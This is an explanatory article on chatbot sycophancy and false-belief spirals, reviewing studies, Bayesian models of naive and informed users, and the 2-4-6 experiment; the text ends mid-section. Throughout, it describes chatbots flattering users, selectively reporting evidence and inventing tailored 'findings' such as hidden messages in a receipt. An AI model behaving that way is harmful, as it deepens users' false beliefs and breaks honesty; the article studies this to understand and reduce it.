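# Why user skepticism can deepen rather than halt chatbot-reinforced false beliefs

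## Chatbot flattery, false-belief spirals and what counts as pushback

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude tend to agree with, validate or praise their users regardless of what is true. Researchers call this sycophancy. It mostly does little harm, as when a chatbot praises a weak poem. But some users have come out of long conversations very confident in false beliefs, for instance that someone is monitoring them or that they have found a uniquely conscious chatbot.

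A false-belief spiral, which many papers call a delusional spiral, is a conversation in which the user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), an account of research on the transcripts of 19 users, describes the usual sequence. A user brings a grandiose, paranoid or imaginary idea, and the chatbot affirms it and sometimes helps build on it. The chatbot then keeps offering attention and reassurance, without the objections a friend or therapist would raise.

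The usual advice to chatbot users is to be more skeptical. Whether that helps depends a good deal on how the chatbot responds to skeptical messages, and therefore on how developers train it.

### How training comes to reward agreement

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust a large neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. The model can then plausibly continue almost any text, including both textbooks and letters from cranks. Post-training turns the model into an assistant, partly through preference training, which adjusts it to give answers that people rate highly.

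In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot usually produces several replies to a prompt, and people rate them or pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second network, the preference model, to predict these judgments so that it can score replies no person has seen. The chatbot then generates new replies, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely.

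Chatbots can learn flattery from the ratings used to train them, even if nobody asks for it. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) point out that raters have ordinary human biases: people prefer information that supports what they already believe, and validation feels good in the short term. Suppose that raters comparing replies of equal quality pick the one that agrees with them 55 times in 100. The preference model learns to score agreement slightly higher. Because the agreeing reply then gets the better score every time, the chatbot drifts toward agreeing nearly always, rather than 55% of the time, unless some other part of the training counteracts this. Dohnány and colleagues class this as proxy failure, which comes from optimizing a simple stand-in for what one really wants, and compare it to treating GDP as a measure of a society's wellbeing.

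Developers no longer rely on ratings alone. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, note that post-training now often includes synthetic data generated from written specifications or constitutions, though human feedback still plays a central role. They also found signs that the old incentive persists. In a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, those with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got thumbs-up ratings at an above-average rate. A preference model trained explicitly to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored the distorting reply higher. The user ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because people who click a feedback button may not be typical users, but this problem doesn't affect the preference model result.

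Preference training also produces a habit that Dohnány and colleagues describe as overcorrection. When a user challenges a correct answer, the chatbot may abandon it more readily than a human partner would. This seems potentially helpful for someone in a false-belief spiral, since the chatbot might also abandon a false claim when challenged.

### The feedback loop

A single flattering reply rarely changes anyone's view of the world, but hundreds of them may. On every turn, the model's input is the conversation so far, or as much of it as fits. A user voices a suspicion, gets a sympathetic reply, and writes the next message with a little more conviction. The input now contains both the stronger message and the chatbot's earlier endorsement, and the next reply builds on both. Dohnány and colleagues call this bidirectional belief amplification. They add that people are badly placed to notice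 it. Users tend to underestimate sycophancy, and in human conversation a confident tone is some evidence that the speaker is right, whereas chatbots often sound confident whether or not they are right.

To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played office workers with different levels of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six assigned personas, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. A third copy rated every message for paranoia. Each side's rating predicted the other side's next one, even after allowing for how paranoid each side had already been. The coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot.

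The experiment provides decent evidence about GPT-4o-mini but very little evidence about people, since no person took part, as the authors largely concede. Every conversation opened with the worker wondering why colleagues had left him out of lunch, and that message included a doubt: "Maybe I'm overthinking this, but it feels intentional." Paranoia could still rise from there. The experiment had no version without the doubt, so it can't show whether the doubt slowed the rise or had no effect.

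In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) divide the chatbot's side of the loop into three parts and call their convergence the amplification spiral. Linguistic alignment is mirroring a user's words and sentence structure. Hyperpersonalized generation is creating new content from the user's own history and ideas. Sycophancy, in the narrower sense, is validating the user and never challenging them. In one case they cite from press reports, a user asked ChatGPT to check a restaurant receipt for hidden messages. The chatbot agreed that the receipt needed analysis, which is sycophancy. It then reported references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend and intelligence agencies, which goes well beyond agreement. A user who learns to discount praise may still have no defense against new "findings" tailored to them.

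Augustin and colleagues present all this as a hypothesis, and they say no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. Each of the three parts has some evidence behind it, but nobody has shown that they combine as described.

The phrase *folie à deux* in the earlier paper's title describes a psychiatric pattern in which two people share and reinforce one delusion. The phrase fits chatbots only loosely. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that in the classical picture a psychotic person passes a delusion to a healthy companion, and a chatbot is not psychotic. The current diagnostic manuals, DSM-5 and ICD-11, have also dropped the condition as a separate diagnosis. Augustin and colleagues keep the phrase as a metaphor for beliefs that drift because no one supplies corrective friction. In a private chat with a sycophantic chatbot, only the user can supply that friction.

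### How common serious cases are, and what to call them

"AI psychosis", a term newspapers often use, is not a diagnosis. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, use it strictly as a descriptive label. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, prefer "AI-associated delusions" because it leaves open both the diagnosis and the direction of causation. A false-belief spiral is a wider category, since it requires only a false belief and rising confidence in it, not an illness. Morrin, Deeley and Pollak (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, think subtle shifts in conviction are more common than outright delusions. They presume such delusions are rare but note that no epidemiological study exists.

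The available figures measure different things. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people, including some who were ill before they used ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues judged from transcripts alone what a conversation could do to a user, and found severe potential for distorting the user's picture of reality in fewer than one in a thousand Claude conversations.

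Hospital records give a much smaller count. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found 28, or 0.013%, whose chatbot use had apparently worsened a psychosis. Seventeen of them were having a first psychotic episode. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Bergson and colleagues see their rate as converging with OpenAI's, but the comparison seems weak because theirs is a share of patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of users in a week. The hospital count is also probably too low, by an unknown amount, because clinicians who never ask about chatbots don't record their use. It also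 misses anyone who spiraled and never saw a psychiatrist.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

OpenAI attaches a caution to its estimate. Detecting rare conversations is like testing for a rare disease: if one person in 10,000 has it, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The arithmetic behind that remark is Bayes' rule, which fixes how far a reasoner should move on new evidence. It is simplest with odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, one chance for against ninety-nine against. For a hypothesis $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

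$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a user comes up with a formula for predicting earthquakes from tide tables and puts the odds that it is sound at 1 to 99. She shows it to a chatbot, which calls it sound. If she assumes the chatbot would say this of a sound formula 80% of the time and of a worthless one 20% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, and her odds rise to 4 to 99, just under 4%. If she returns with refinements, gets seven such verdicts in all and treats each as an independent assessment, she multiplies her original odds by 4 seven times and ends up at 16,384 to 99, or 99.4% sure.

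Now suppose the chatbot would have praised the formula whatever its merits. Praise is then equally probable whether the formula is right or wrong, so the true ratio is 1, and her odds should have stayed at 1 to 99 however many replies she received. She multiplied correctly but assumed the wrong ratio.

If she decides that the chatbot flatters everyone and sets all seven ratios back to 1, her confidence in the formula returns to where it began. To go lower, she needs evidence that is more probable if the formula is worthless than if it works, such as an earthquake it missed. If she tells the chatbot about her doubt, its reply is new evidence with its own ratio.

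### Five kinds of pushback

Pushback is anything the user writes that doubts the claim, the chatbot or the user's own judgment. These are different things to doubt, and there is more than one way to do it. The user with the earthquake formula might write any of the following (the messages are invented):

- Doubting the claim: "I don't believe tides can predict earthquakes."
- Doubting herself: "Am I crazy to think I've found something here?"
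- Accusing the chatbot of flattery: "You're only saying this to please me."
- Demanding evidence: "Show me one published earthquake date that this formula gets right."
- Offering a counter-argument: "It missed last year's three biggest earthquakes, so it can't work."

At least two tendencies affect the chatbot's reply. Sycophancy pushes it toward whatever would please the person who wrote the latest message. Self-consistency, the tendency to keep asserting what it has already said in the conversation, pushes it to keep endorsing the formula. When the user doubts the claim outright, these tendencies conflict, because agreeing with her now means dropping the formula. A chatbot prone to overcorrection may well drop it.

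A user who expresses self-doubt by asking "Am I crazy?" is close to asking for comfort, and the pleasing reply is no. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) titled their case report of new psychosis in a chatbot user *You're Not Crazy*. Reassuring a person is different from endorsing her theory, but a short reply can easily do both, and sycophancy and self-consistency both favor such a reply here.

When she accuses the chatbot of flattery, she is criticizing its behavior and saying nothing about the earthquakes. The chatbot can respond by apologizing and promising to be candid, without re-examining the formula. If it then repeats its old verdict as its honest opinion, she may reasonably but wrongly treat that verdict as stronger evidence than the earlier ones. The accusation could equally prompt the chatbot to reassess the formula properly.

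A demand for evidence asks the chatbot to produce more material. A chatbot with access to an earthquake catalog might find that the formula fails. Without one, it might invent a match, because models generate false information that sounds highly confident. The counter-argument constrains the reply most, since the chatbot has to concede the three missed earthquakes or explain them away. But explaining them away is not hard for a chatbot that writes fluently, and a user who sees her best objection answered may drop it for good.

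Wording probably matters within each kind as well. Augustin and colleagues cite work suggesting that replies become more sycophantic when users state beliefs with more certainty and in the first person. A doubt added to a confident "I've discovered" may therefore have less effect than the same doubt on its own. All of this is reasoning from how the models work, so it can't establish which influence is stronger in practice.

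### The weaker and the stronger claim

People often make two claims about user skepticism together. The weaker claim is that it does not reliably stop a false-belief spiral. The stronger claim is that a user who voices her doubts can end up more convinced of the falsehood than if she had continued the same conversation without voicing them.

The weaker claim needs only examples of skeptical users who spiral anyway, which could come from computer simulations of ideally rational users. The stronger claim requires comparing users who push back with users who don't. Suppose 30 of every 100 silent users end up convinced of a falsehood, compared with 10 of every 100 who push back. The weaker claim is true in this case, because some users who pushed back were still convinced. But pushback reduced the harm by two thirds, so it would be harmful to advise people that doubt backfires. For pushback to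 make things worse overall, more than 30 of every 100 users who push back would have to end up convinced. That might happen with some kinds of message and not others, such as "am I crazy?" but not the three missed earthquakes, and an average over all five kinds would hide the difference.

The claims also differ in mechanism. Doubt that a user never types can change the likelihood ratio she assigns to a reply, but it can't change the reply. So if skepticism backfires because the chatbot responds with a better defense, the user must have typed her doubts. Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, two ChatGPT users, voiced doubts partway through their conversations and went on believing. Individual stories like theirs bear more directly on the weaker claim than on the stronger one, because nobody can rerun the conversations without the doubts.

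## The case that a perfectly rational user can still be misled

Researchers can rerun a simulated conversation thousands of times with one thing changed, which they can't do with the real conversations of Brooks and Torres. They can also make the simulated user reason perfectly, so if she becomes sure of a falsehood, wishful thinking and carelessness can't be the cause. Two papers from February 2026 study such users, one mainly by simulation and the other by a short proof and an experiment. In both, a user who assumes the chatbot is impartial can become nearly certain of something false while always applying Bayes' rule correctly.

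### The four steps of a round

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a conversation about a question with two possible answers. The example in The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, a press account of the work, is whether vaccines are safe. Suppose that they are, so the false hypothesis is that they are dangerous. Each round then has four steps:

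1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time and says they are safe the other 30%.
2. The chatbot privately collects two pieces of data. The data are noisy: each piece points to danger with probability 2/5 if vaccines are safe, and 3/5 if they are dangerous.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of data. With probability $1-\pi$ it is impartial and truthfully reports one of the two at random. With probability $\pi$, the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user just stated.
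4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The naive user carries out step 4 as if $\pi$ were zero. She starts with 50% confidence in the falsehood, and each conversation lasts 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each value of $\pi$ and counted the catastrophic spirals, in which her confidence reaches at least 99%.

Since the naive user takes every report for a fair draw, a report of danger has a likelihood ratio of (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5. It multiplies her odds by 1.5, and a report of safety divides them by 1.5. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so after $n$ more reports of danger than of safety her odds on the falsehood are

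$$1 \times 1.5^{\,n}$$

A confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. Eleven net confirmations give odds of 86 to 1, and twelve give 130 to 1, or 99.2%. So twelve are enough to take her from complete uncertainty to a catastrophic spiral.

An impartial chatbot will occasionally lead her there too, because two in five pieces of data point the wrong way. The chance that misleading reports ever outnumber accurate ones by twelve is $(2/3)^{12}$, or about 0.8%. This is the baseline for judging the sycophantic chatbots.

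### A chatbot that can invent evidence

A fabricating sycophant can report data that don't exist. At $\pi = 1$ it always echoes the user's stated opinion, so what she hears no longer depends on whether vaccines are safe. At first she is equally likely to say "safe" or "dangerous". If she says "dangerous", the chatbot confirms it and she becomes 60% sure, which makes her more likely to say "dangerous" again. After five net confirmations she is 88% sure and will rarely say anything else.

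As The Decoder reports, half of the simulated users at $\pi = 1$ ended up more than 99% confident in the falsehood. The other half became just as sure of the truth, for equally bad reasons. The split is even because the user starts at exactly 50% and the chatbot treats the true and false opinions identically, so which one she comes to believe depends on early luck. With the same parameters, a user who starts 60% sure of the falsehood has about a 74% chance of ending up certain of it. The 50% figure mostly reflects the assumed starting point and is not a forecast for real users.

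Real chatbots presumably don't flatter on every turn, so the results for low values of $\pi$ matter more. Chandra and colleagues found significantly more catastrophic spirals than the baseline even at $\pi = 0.1$. With 10,000 runs per setting, though, a small increase can be statistically significant. Suppose the user's confidence in the falsehood is $b$. The chance that the next report favors the falsehood is

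$$0.4(1-\pi) + \pi b$$

At $\pi = 0.1$, the chance that a message supports the false belief stays below one half even when $b$ is close to 1. A spiral therefore requires a chance run of misleading messages, which sycophancy prolongs. Her probability of ever reaching 99% confidence in the false belief works out to at most about 3%, compared with 0.8% for the impartial chatbot, and a long enough conversation would bring her back to the truth. Once $\pi$ exceeds 1/6, a strong false belief can sustain itself, because a sufficiently convinced user then hears more support for it than opposition.

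To separate the effect of flattery from that of false information, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invents data without regard to the user's opinion. This random fabricator misled fewer naive users than the fabricating sycophant did, which is their main evidence that sycophancy itself contributes. It still misled some, because a user who treats random data as evidence will sometimes get a long run in one direction.

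### A chatbot that can only report the truth

Preventing chatbots from inventing things is only a partial remedy. The factual sycophant has to report one of the two real pieces of data, but it can choose which. Naive users spiraled less often with it than with either fabricating chatbot, but the rate still rose with $\pi$, and the rise was again significant at $\pi = 0.1$.

The parameters explain both the protection and its limits. Vaccines are safe, so each piece of data points to safety with probability 3/5. Both pieces point to safety 9 times in 25, both point to danger 4 times in 25, and they split the other 12 times. Take $\pi = 1$. If the user says "dangerous", the chatbot can support her unless both pieces point to safety, so it reports danger 16 times in 25, or 64% of the time. If she says "safe", it reports danger only when it has nothing else, which is 4 times in 25, or 16%. For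 a user with confidence $b$ in the falsehood, the chance of a report that favors it is

$$0.64b + 0.16(1-b) = 0.16 + 0.48b$$

This exceeds one half when $b$ is greater than 0.34/0.48, or about 71%. It follows from the paper's parameters that a naive user who is less sure than this drifts toward the truth on average, even though the chatbot tries to please her every time. If she is more than 71% sure, she drifts further into the falsehood on average. (The average here is of net confirmations, which is to say of the logarithm of her odds. Her average probability only begins to rise above 86%, because near certainty a contrary report takes away more than a confirming one adds.)

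Starting from 50%, she needs three net confirmations to cross the 71% line, and most users never get three. The table compares the chatbots at $\pi = 1$, with the impartial one for reference. Its figures are calculated from the parameters, assuming the random fabricator's inventions are equally likely to point either way.

| Chatbot | Chance that a report favors the falsehood | Confidence above which most reports favor it | Naive users who reach 99% at some point in 100 rounds |
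|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 0.40 | never | under 1% |
| Factual sycophant | 0.16 + 0.48b | 71% | about 15% |
| Random fabricator | 0.50 | never | about 23% |
| Fabricating sycophant | b | 50% | about 50% |

Many of the random fabricator's victims would wander back out again, since nothing holds them at 99%. The factual sycophant's victims mostly would not.

Users in the model also push back at times. A user who is 80% sure that vaccines are dangerous still says they are safe in one round out of five, and a sycophantic chatbot immediately changes sides. With the factual sycophant, the chance of a report favoring the falsehood drops from 64% to 16% in that round. Voicing doubt about the claim always helps in this model, and voicing it more often would help more. Users spiral anyway because they voice doubt less often as they become more convinced. This supports the weaker claim that skepticism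 can fail to halt a false belief. The model can't support the stronger claim that skepticism deepens the belief, because its chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion and never defends what it said before.

### Why evidence made to fit a belief teaches nothing

Batista and Griffiths (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* with a less strategic chatbot. It produces examples one would expect to see if the user's hypothesis were right, but doesn't look for the most flattering evidence.

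The user starts with some data $d_0$ and has a degree of belief $p(h \mid d_0)$ in each hypothesis $h$. She picks a hypothesis $h^*$ with probability equal to her belief in it and tells the chatbot. An impartial chatbot would ignore $h^*$ and draw an example, $d_1$, from the real world. With enough such examples, she would settle on the hypothesis that best fits the world. The sycophantic chatbot instead draws $d_1$ from $p(d \mid h^*)$, the distribution of data the world would produce if $h^*$ were true. She treats the example as independent evidence and updates her beliefs as usual.

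Batista and Griffiths then average her new belief over everything she might have said and every example she might have received:

$$\int \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)} \; \sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0)\; \mathrm{d}d_1 \;=\; p(h \mid d_0)$$

The sum in the denominator is the probability she assigned to the example, and the sum on the right is its actual probability given how the chatbot works. They are equal, so they cancel, and what remains integrates to her original belief. Because the examples come from her own expectations, on average they can't move her toward or away from the truth.

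Suppose a user is 70% sure of hypothesis A and 30% sure of B, and that a certain kind of example turns up 80% of the time under A and 20% under B. She will see such an example 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), and her confidence in A will rise to 90%. The other 38% of the time she will see something else, and her confidence will fall to 37%. The average of these two confidence levels, weighted by how often each occurs, is the 70% she started with.

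Individual users can become more certain even while average confidence in A stays the same. A user who has told the chatbot A keeps receiving examples drawn from A, so she becomes more confident in A. If this continues, about 70 of every 100 such users become practically certain of A and the other 30 practically certain of B. If B is true, those 70 are sure of a falsehood, and the only real evidence any of the 100 ever had was $d_0$. Batista and Griffiths stress that none of this requires confirmation bias or a wish to be right.

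The proof is more general than the simulations in that it holds for any number of hypotheses. The vaccine model produces the more extreme result because its sycophant picks the most supportive report available. A user who starts out 60% confident has a 74% chance of ending up certain in that model, compared with 60% under Batista and Griffiths' sampling rule.

### The 2-4-6 experiment

To test whether people behave like this, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 participants for a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. People tend to guess something narrow, such as "numbers going up by two", and then look for cases that fit the guess. In this version, the real rule was that all three numbers are even.

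Each participant had three rounds with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. In each round they saw a sequence, guessed the rule behind it and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. The first sequence was 2-4-6, and the later ones depended on the version of the chatbot. The confirming version was instructed to offer sequences that fit both the guess and the real rule, which in effect made it a factual sycophant. If the guess was "going up by two", it might offer 8-10-12. The disconfirming version was instructed to offer sequences that fit the real rule but not the guess, such as 2-8-14. A third version used a preset list of random even numbers, regardless of the guess. The default version had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

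| Chatbot version | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, round 1 to round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth version, which was told to praise the participant's thinking but not how to choose sequences, had a discovery rate of 11.8%.

In the most striking comparison, people who saw random sequences discovered the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot (p < .001). That comparison was exploratory, however, and the ones Batista and Griffiths had registered in advance gave weaker evidence. They predicted that fewer people would find the rule with the confirming version than with the disconfirming one, and fewer did, but the difference was not significant (p = .143). The default chatbot also did worse than the disconfirming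 one, but this difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = .043), and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero.

Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the default chatbot acts much like one told to confirm. The two did not differ significantly in discovery (p = .686) or confidence (p = .159), and both differences passed an equivalence test. But the margin for the discovery test was 11.9 percentage points, which is wide for rates of 5.9% and 8.4%, so equivalence in discovery seems plausible but poorly established.

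The results for confidence are stronger. The confirming and disconfirming versions ended up 30 points apart (p < .001). Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming version and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one. So people who were wrong became surer when the chatbot gave them confirming examples, all of which were true. The 57-point drop with random sequences is harder to interpret, because 16.1% of that group never gave a final rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group.

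Random sequences did better than sequences chosen to contradict the participant, which is a bit surprising. This is probably because 2-8-14 disproves "going up by two" but is consistent with "even numbers in increasing order", while a random list can violate assumptions the participant never thought to state. If so, a source that ignores the user's opinion may be more useful to her than one that sets out to oppose it.

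These results do not amount to a spiral. The median participant spent 5.4 minutes on the study, and the default chatbot's average effect was 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. The results support the mechanism over three rounds but do not show how far it would go over hundreds of rounds.

### Whether a user with a wrong assumption is "ideal"

One might object that the naive user isn't ideal. She calculates correctly, but she is completely certain that the chatbot is impartial, which is false.

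Whether the naive user counts as rational depends on the standard applied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms. Degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, and new evidence must change them by conditionalization, which is what Bayes' rule does. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent starting beliefs, and the naive user's beliefs are coherent. But Bayesians disagree about whether coherence also forbids complete certainty about matters of fact. If it does, she fails, because she is certain that the chatbot is impartial, and that is a matter of fact. Since Bayes' rule can never lower a probability of exactly 1, she would remain certain of this even after the chatbot had agreed with her a thousand times.

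Economists call this situation misspecified learning. The textbook treatment in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that someone who has ruled out the true source of her data will, with enough data, become certain of whichever remaining possibility is closest to the truth. Closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence (roughly, how badly one probability distribution predicts data that come from another). *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends the analysis to people whose actions influence what they observe, such as anyone talking to a sycophant.

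The naive user in the vaccine model assumes that either vaccines are dangerous and 60% of reports will point to danger, or they are safe and 40% will. Once she is convinced of the danger, 64% of the reports she gets from a fully sycophantic factual chatbot point to danger. This is closer to 60% than to 40%, so she stays convinced, and it is close enough to 60% that she has little reason to question her assumption. If the sycophantic chatbot fabricates reports, all of them point to danger. When she expects 60%, the probability of twelve confirmations in a row is about 0.2%, which ought to alert a reasoner capable of suspicion. The objection is therefore strong against the 50% result for fabricating chatbots, but much weaker against the results for truthful ones.

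The word "ideal" causes a different problem when people use it to draw conclusions about everyone else. According to The Decoder, the researchers regard their rational user as an upper limit on human robustness, so that real people should be expected to do worse. This doesn't follow for the naive user. Bayes' rule is the best way to learn if one's assumptions about the source are right, and it can lose that advantage if they are wrong. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) describes a case in which a learner who departs from Bayes' rule arrives at the correct causal model while a Bayesian with the same mistaken assumptions does not. A stubborn person who hardly reacts to anything a chatbot tells her could easily outperform the naive ideal user. The naive results support a narrower conclusion, which is that careful reasoning about the content of the replies doesn't protect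 a user who is wrong about where they come from. (Chandra and colleagues also simulate a user who knows the chatbot may be flattering her. She spirals less often, but still sometimes.)

Users may commonly assume that a chatbot is impartial, even if that assumption is unreasonable. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which participants tended to regard sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. The chatbots affected how extreme and certain people's attitudes became mainly by presenting one-sided facts, while validation mostly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. Both findings fit the two formal accounts, in which the selection of evidence causes the harm and praise plays no part.

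### Two answers, toy tasks and real decisions

The vaccine model also reduces a belief to a choice between two answers. Users' actual false beliefs have more structure. For example, a user can move from "my formula works" to "my formula is interesting but unproven" without adopting the opposite view. Batista and Griffiths' proof largely resolves this problem because it doesn't depend on the number of hypotheses.

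A follow-up model helps less than it might seem to. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe belief as a continuously changing quantity $H$, the logarithm of the odds on the delusional view. When the user has no prior leaning either way, and leaving outside information aside, their equation reduces to

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = aH - 2r \sinh H$$

The first term is the feedback loop. Its strength $a$ is the product of how much the chatbot echoes the user and how much she likes being flattered. The second term pulls her back toward indecision at a rate set by $r$. If $a$ is less than $2r$, she returns to $H = 0$. Above that threshold, $H = 0$ becomes unstable, and she ends up in one of two self-sustaining states, one delusional and one accurate. This resembles the vaccine model, where a false belief can sustain itself once the sycophancy rate is high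 enough. But the model still has only two opposed views. It also assumes the amplification that Chandra and colleagues derive, and its user drifts back toward indecision without new evidence, which a Bayesian would not do. It therefore illustrates the threshold more than it independently supports it.

The complaint about abstract tasks is more serious. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that a number puzzle carries low stakes and that the effect could be weaker or stronger for political and social beliefs. The best evidence on a wider range of tasks conflicts with their results. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support an economic policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked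 to a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the participant's leaning. If people took these at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted this. Instead, the two groups moved closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between them. With a chatbot prompted to be more sycophantic, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the groups barely converged, but they still didn't move apart.

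This is good evidence against the idea that any contact with a sycophantic chatbot makes people more extreme, but weaker evidence against spirals. The average conversation had about nine messages, half of them from the participant, while a naive user in the vaccine model needs at least twelve chatbot replies to go from 50% to 99% confidence. The participants had also only just formed their leanings, on decisions they had probably never thought about before. The vaccine model predicts improvement for people who only mildly favor a view. Below 71% confidence, even a factual sycophant that flatters on every turn gives a naive user enough real information to move them toward the truth. The experiment included no one who was already convinced and still talking to the chatbot, as Brooks and Torres were.

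Conlon and Schwardmann's other explanation is that their participants were not naive. In their formal model, users who correctly anticipate the slant subtract it and keep the information, so the amount of sycophancy doesn't affect their choices. Sycophancy does harm only when it exceeds what users are used to or when they don't expect it. Consistent with this, participants who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than those who used them less often.

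## How far suspicion protects a rational user

The naive user in the vaccine model never considers that the chatbot might be flattering her. Chandra and colleagues therefore repeated their simulations with an informed user, who knows that it might flatter her and tries to estimate how often it does. She represents someone who has taken a warning about sycophancy seriously. Brooks and Torres both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but kept spiraling. They may have reasoned badly, or suspicion may not fully protect even a perfect reasoner.

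### A user who estimates the flattery

The informed user sits at the top of a hierarchy in which each level reasons about the one below:

- Level 0 is an impartial chatbot, which reports a random piece of real data.
- Level 1 is the naive user, who assumes she is talking to the level-0 chatbot.
- Level 2 is the sycophantic chatbot, which chooses the report that would most strengthen a naive user's stated opinion.
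- Level 3 is the informed user, who knows how the level-2 chatbot chooses its reports but not how often it does this instead of replying impartially.

That frequency is the sycophancy rate π. She starts by considering every value of π from 0 to 1 equally likely (a uniform prior), so her first estimate is 0.5. Each reply changes her beliefs about both vaccines and π. If she says that vaccines are dangerous and the chatbot agrees, she has some evidence that they are dangerous and some evidence that the chatbot is sycophantic, and Bayes' rule determines how much of each. The rest of the model stays the same.

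By the end of a conversation, the user's estimate of π tends to be higher when the true value is higher. When a fabricating chatbot is very sycophantic, she usually concludes that she has no reliable source, and her belief about vaccines stays near 50%. When it is only mildly sycophantic, she slightly discounts what it tells her and moves toward the truth.

Informed users had far fewer catastrophic spirals than naive users at every level of sycophancy (π), but they still had more than they would with an impartial chatbot. When the sycophant could fabricate data, this increase was significant for π from 0.1 to 0.5, and the rate declined from 0.6 upward. When it could report only real data, the increase was significant from 0.2 upward, and the rate kept rising with π. The fabricating sycophant was more dangerous than the truthful one for naive users but less dangerous for informed users.

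### What agreement is worth

The discount she applies follows from the model's parameters. Suppose she states a view to a factual sycophant. If the view is true, an impartial reply supports it 60% of the time and a sycophantic one 84%, because the sycophant fails only when both pieces of data go against her. If the view is false, the figures are 40% and 64%. Mixing the two kinds of reply in the proportions $1-\pi$ and $\pi$ gives

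$$P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{true}) = 0.6 + 0.24\pi, \qquad P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{false}) = 0.4 + 0.24\pi$$

The likelihood ratio of agreement is the first divided by the second. For a fabricating sycophant, which can always find something agreeable to report, the ratio is $(0.6+0.4\pi)/(0.4+0.6\pi)$. The table shows how strongly each kind of reply counts for or against her stated view.

| Reply | π = 0 | π = 0.5 | π = 1 |
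|---|---|---|---|
| Factual sycophant agrees (for her view) | 1.50 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Factual sycophant disagrees (against it) | 1.50 | 1.71 | 2.25 |
| Fabricating sycophant agrees (for her view) | 1.50 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| Fabricating sycophant disagrees (against it) | 1.50 | 1.50 | never happens |

Agreement from a fabricating sycophant becomes worthless as π approaches 1, but agreement from a factual sycophant always keeps some value because the data it reports are real. A factual sycophant's disagreement becomes more informative as π rises, since a chatbot looking for supporting data must have found none.

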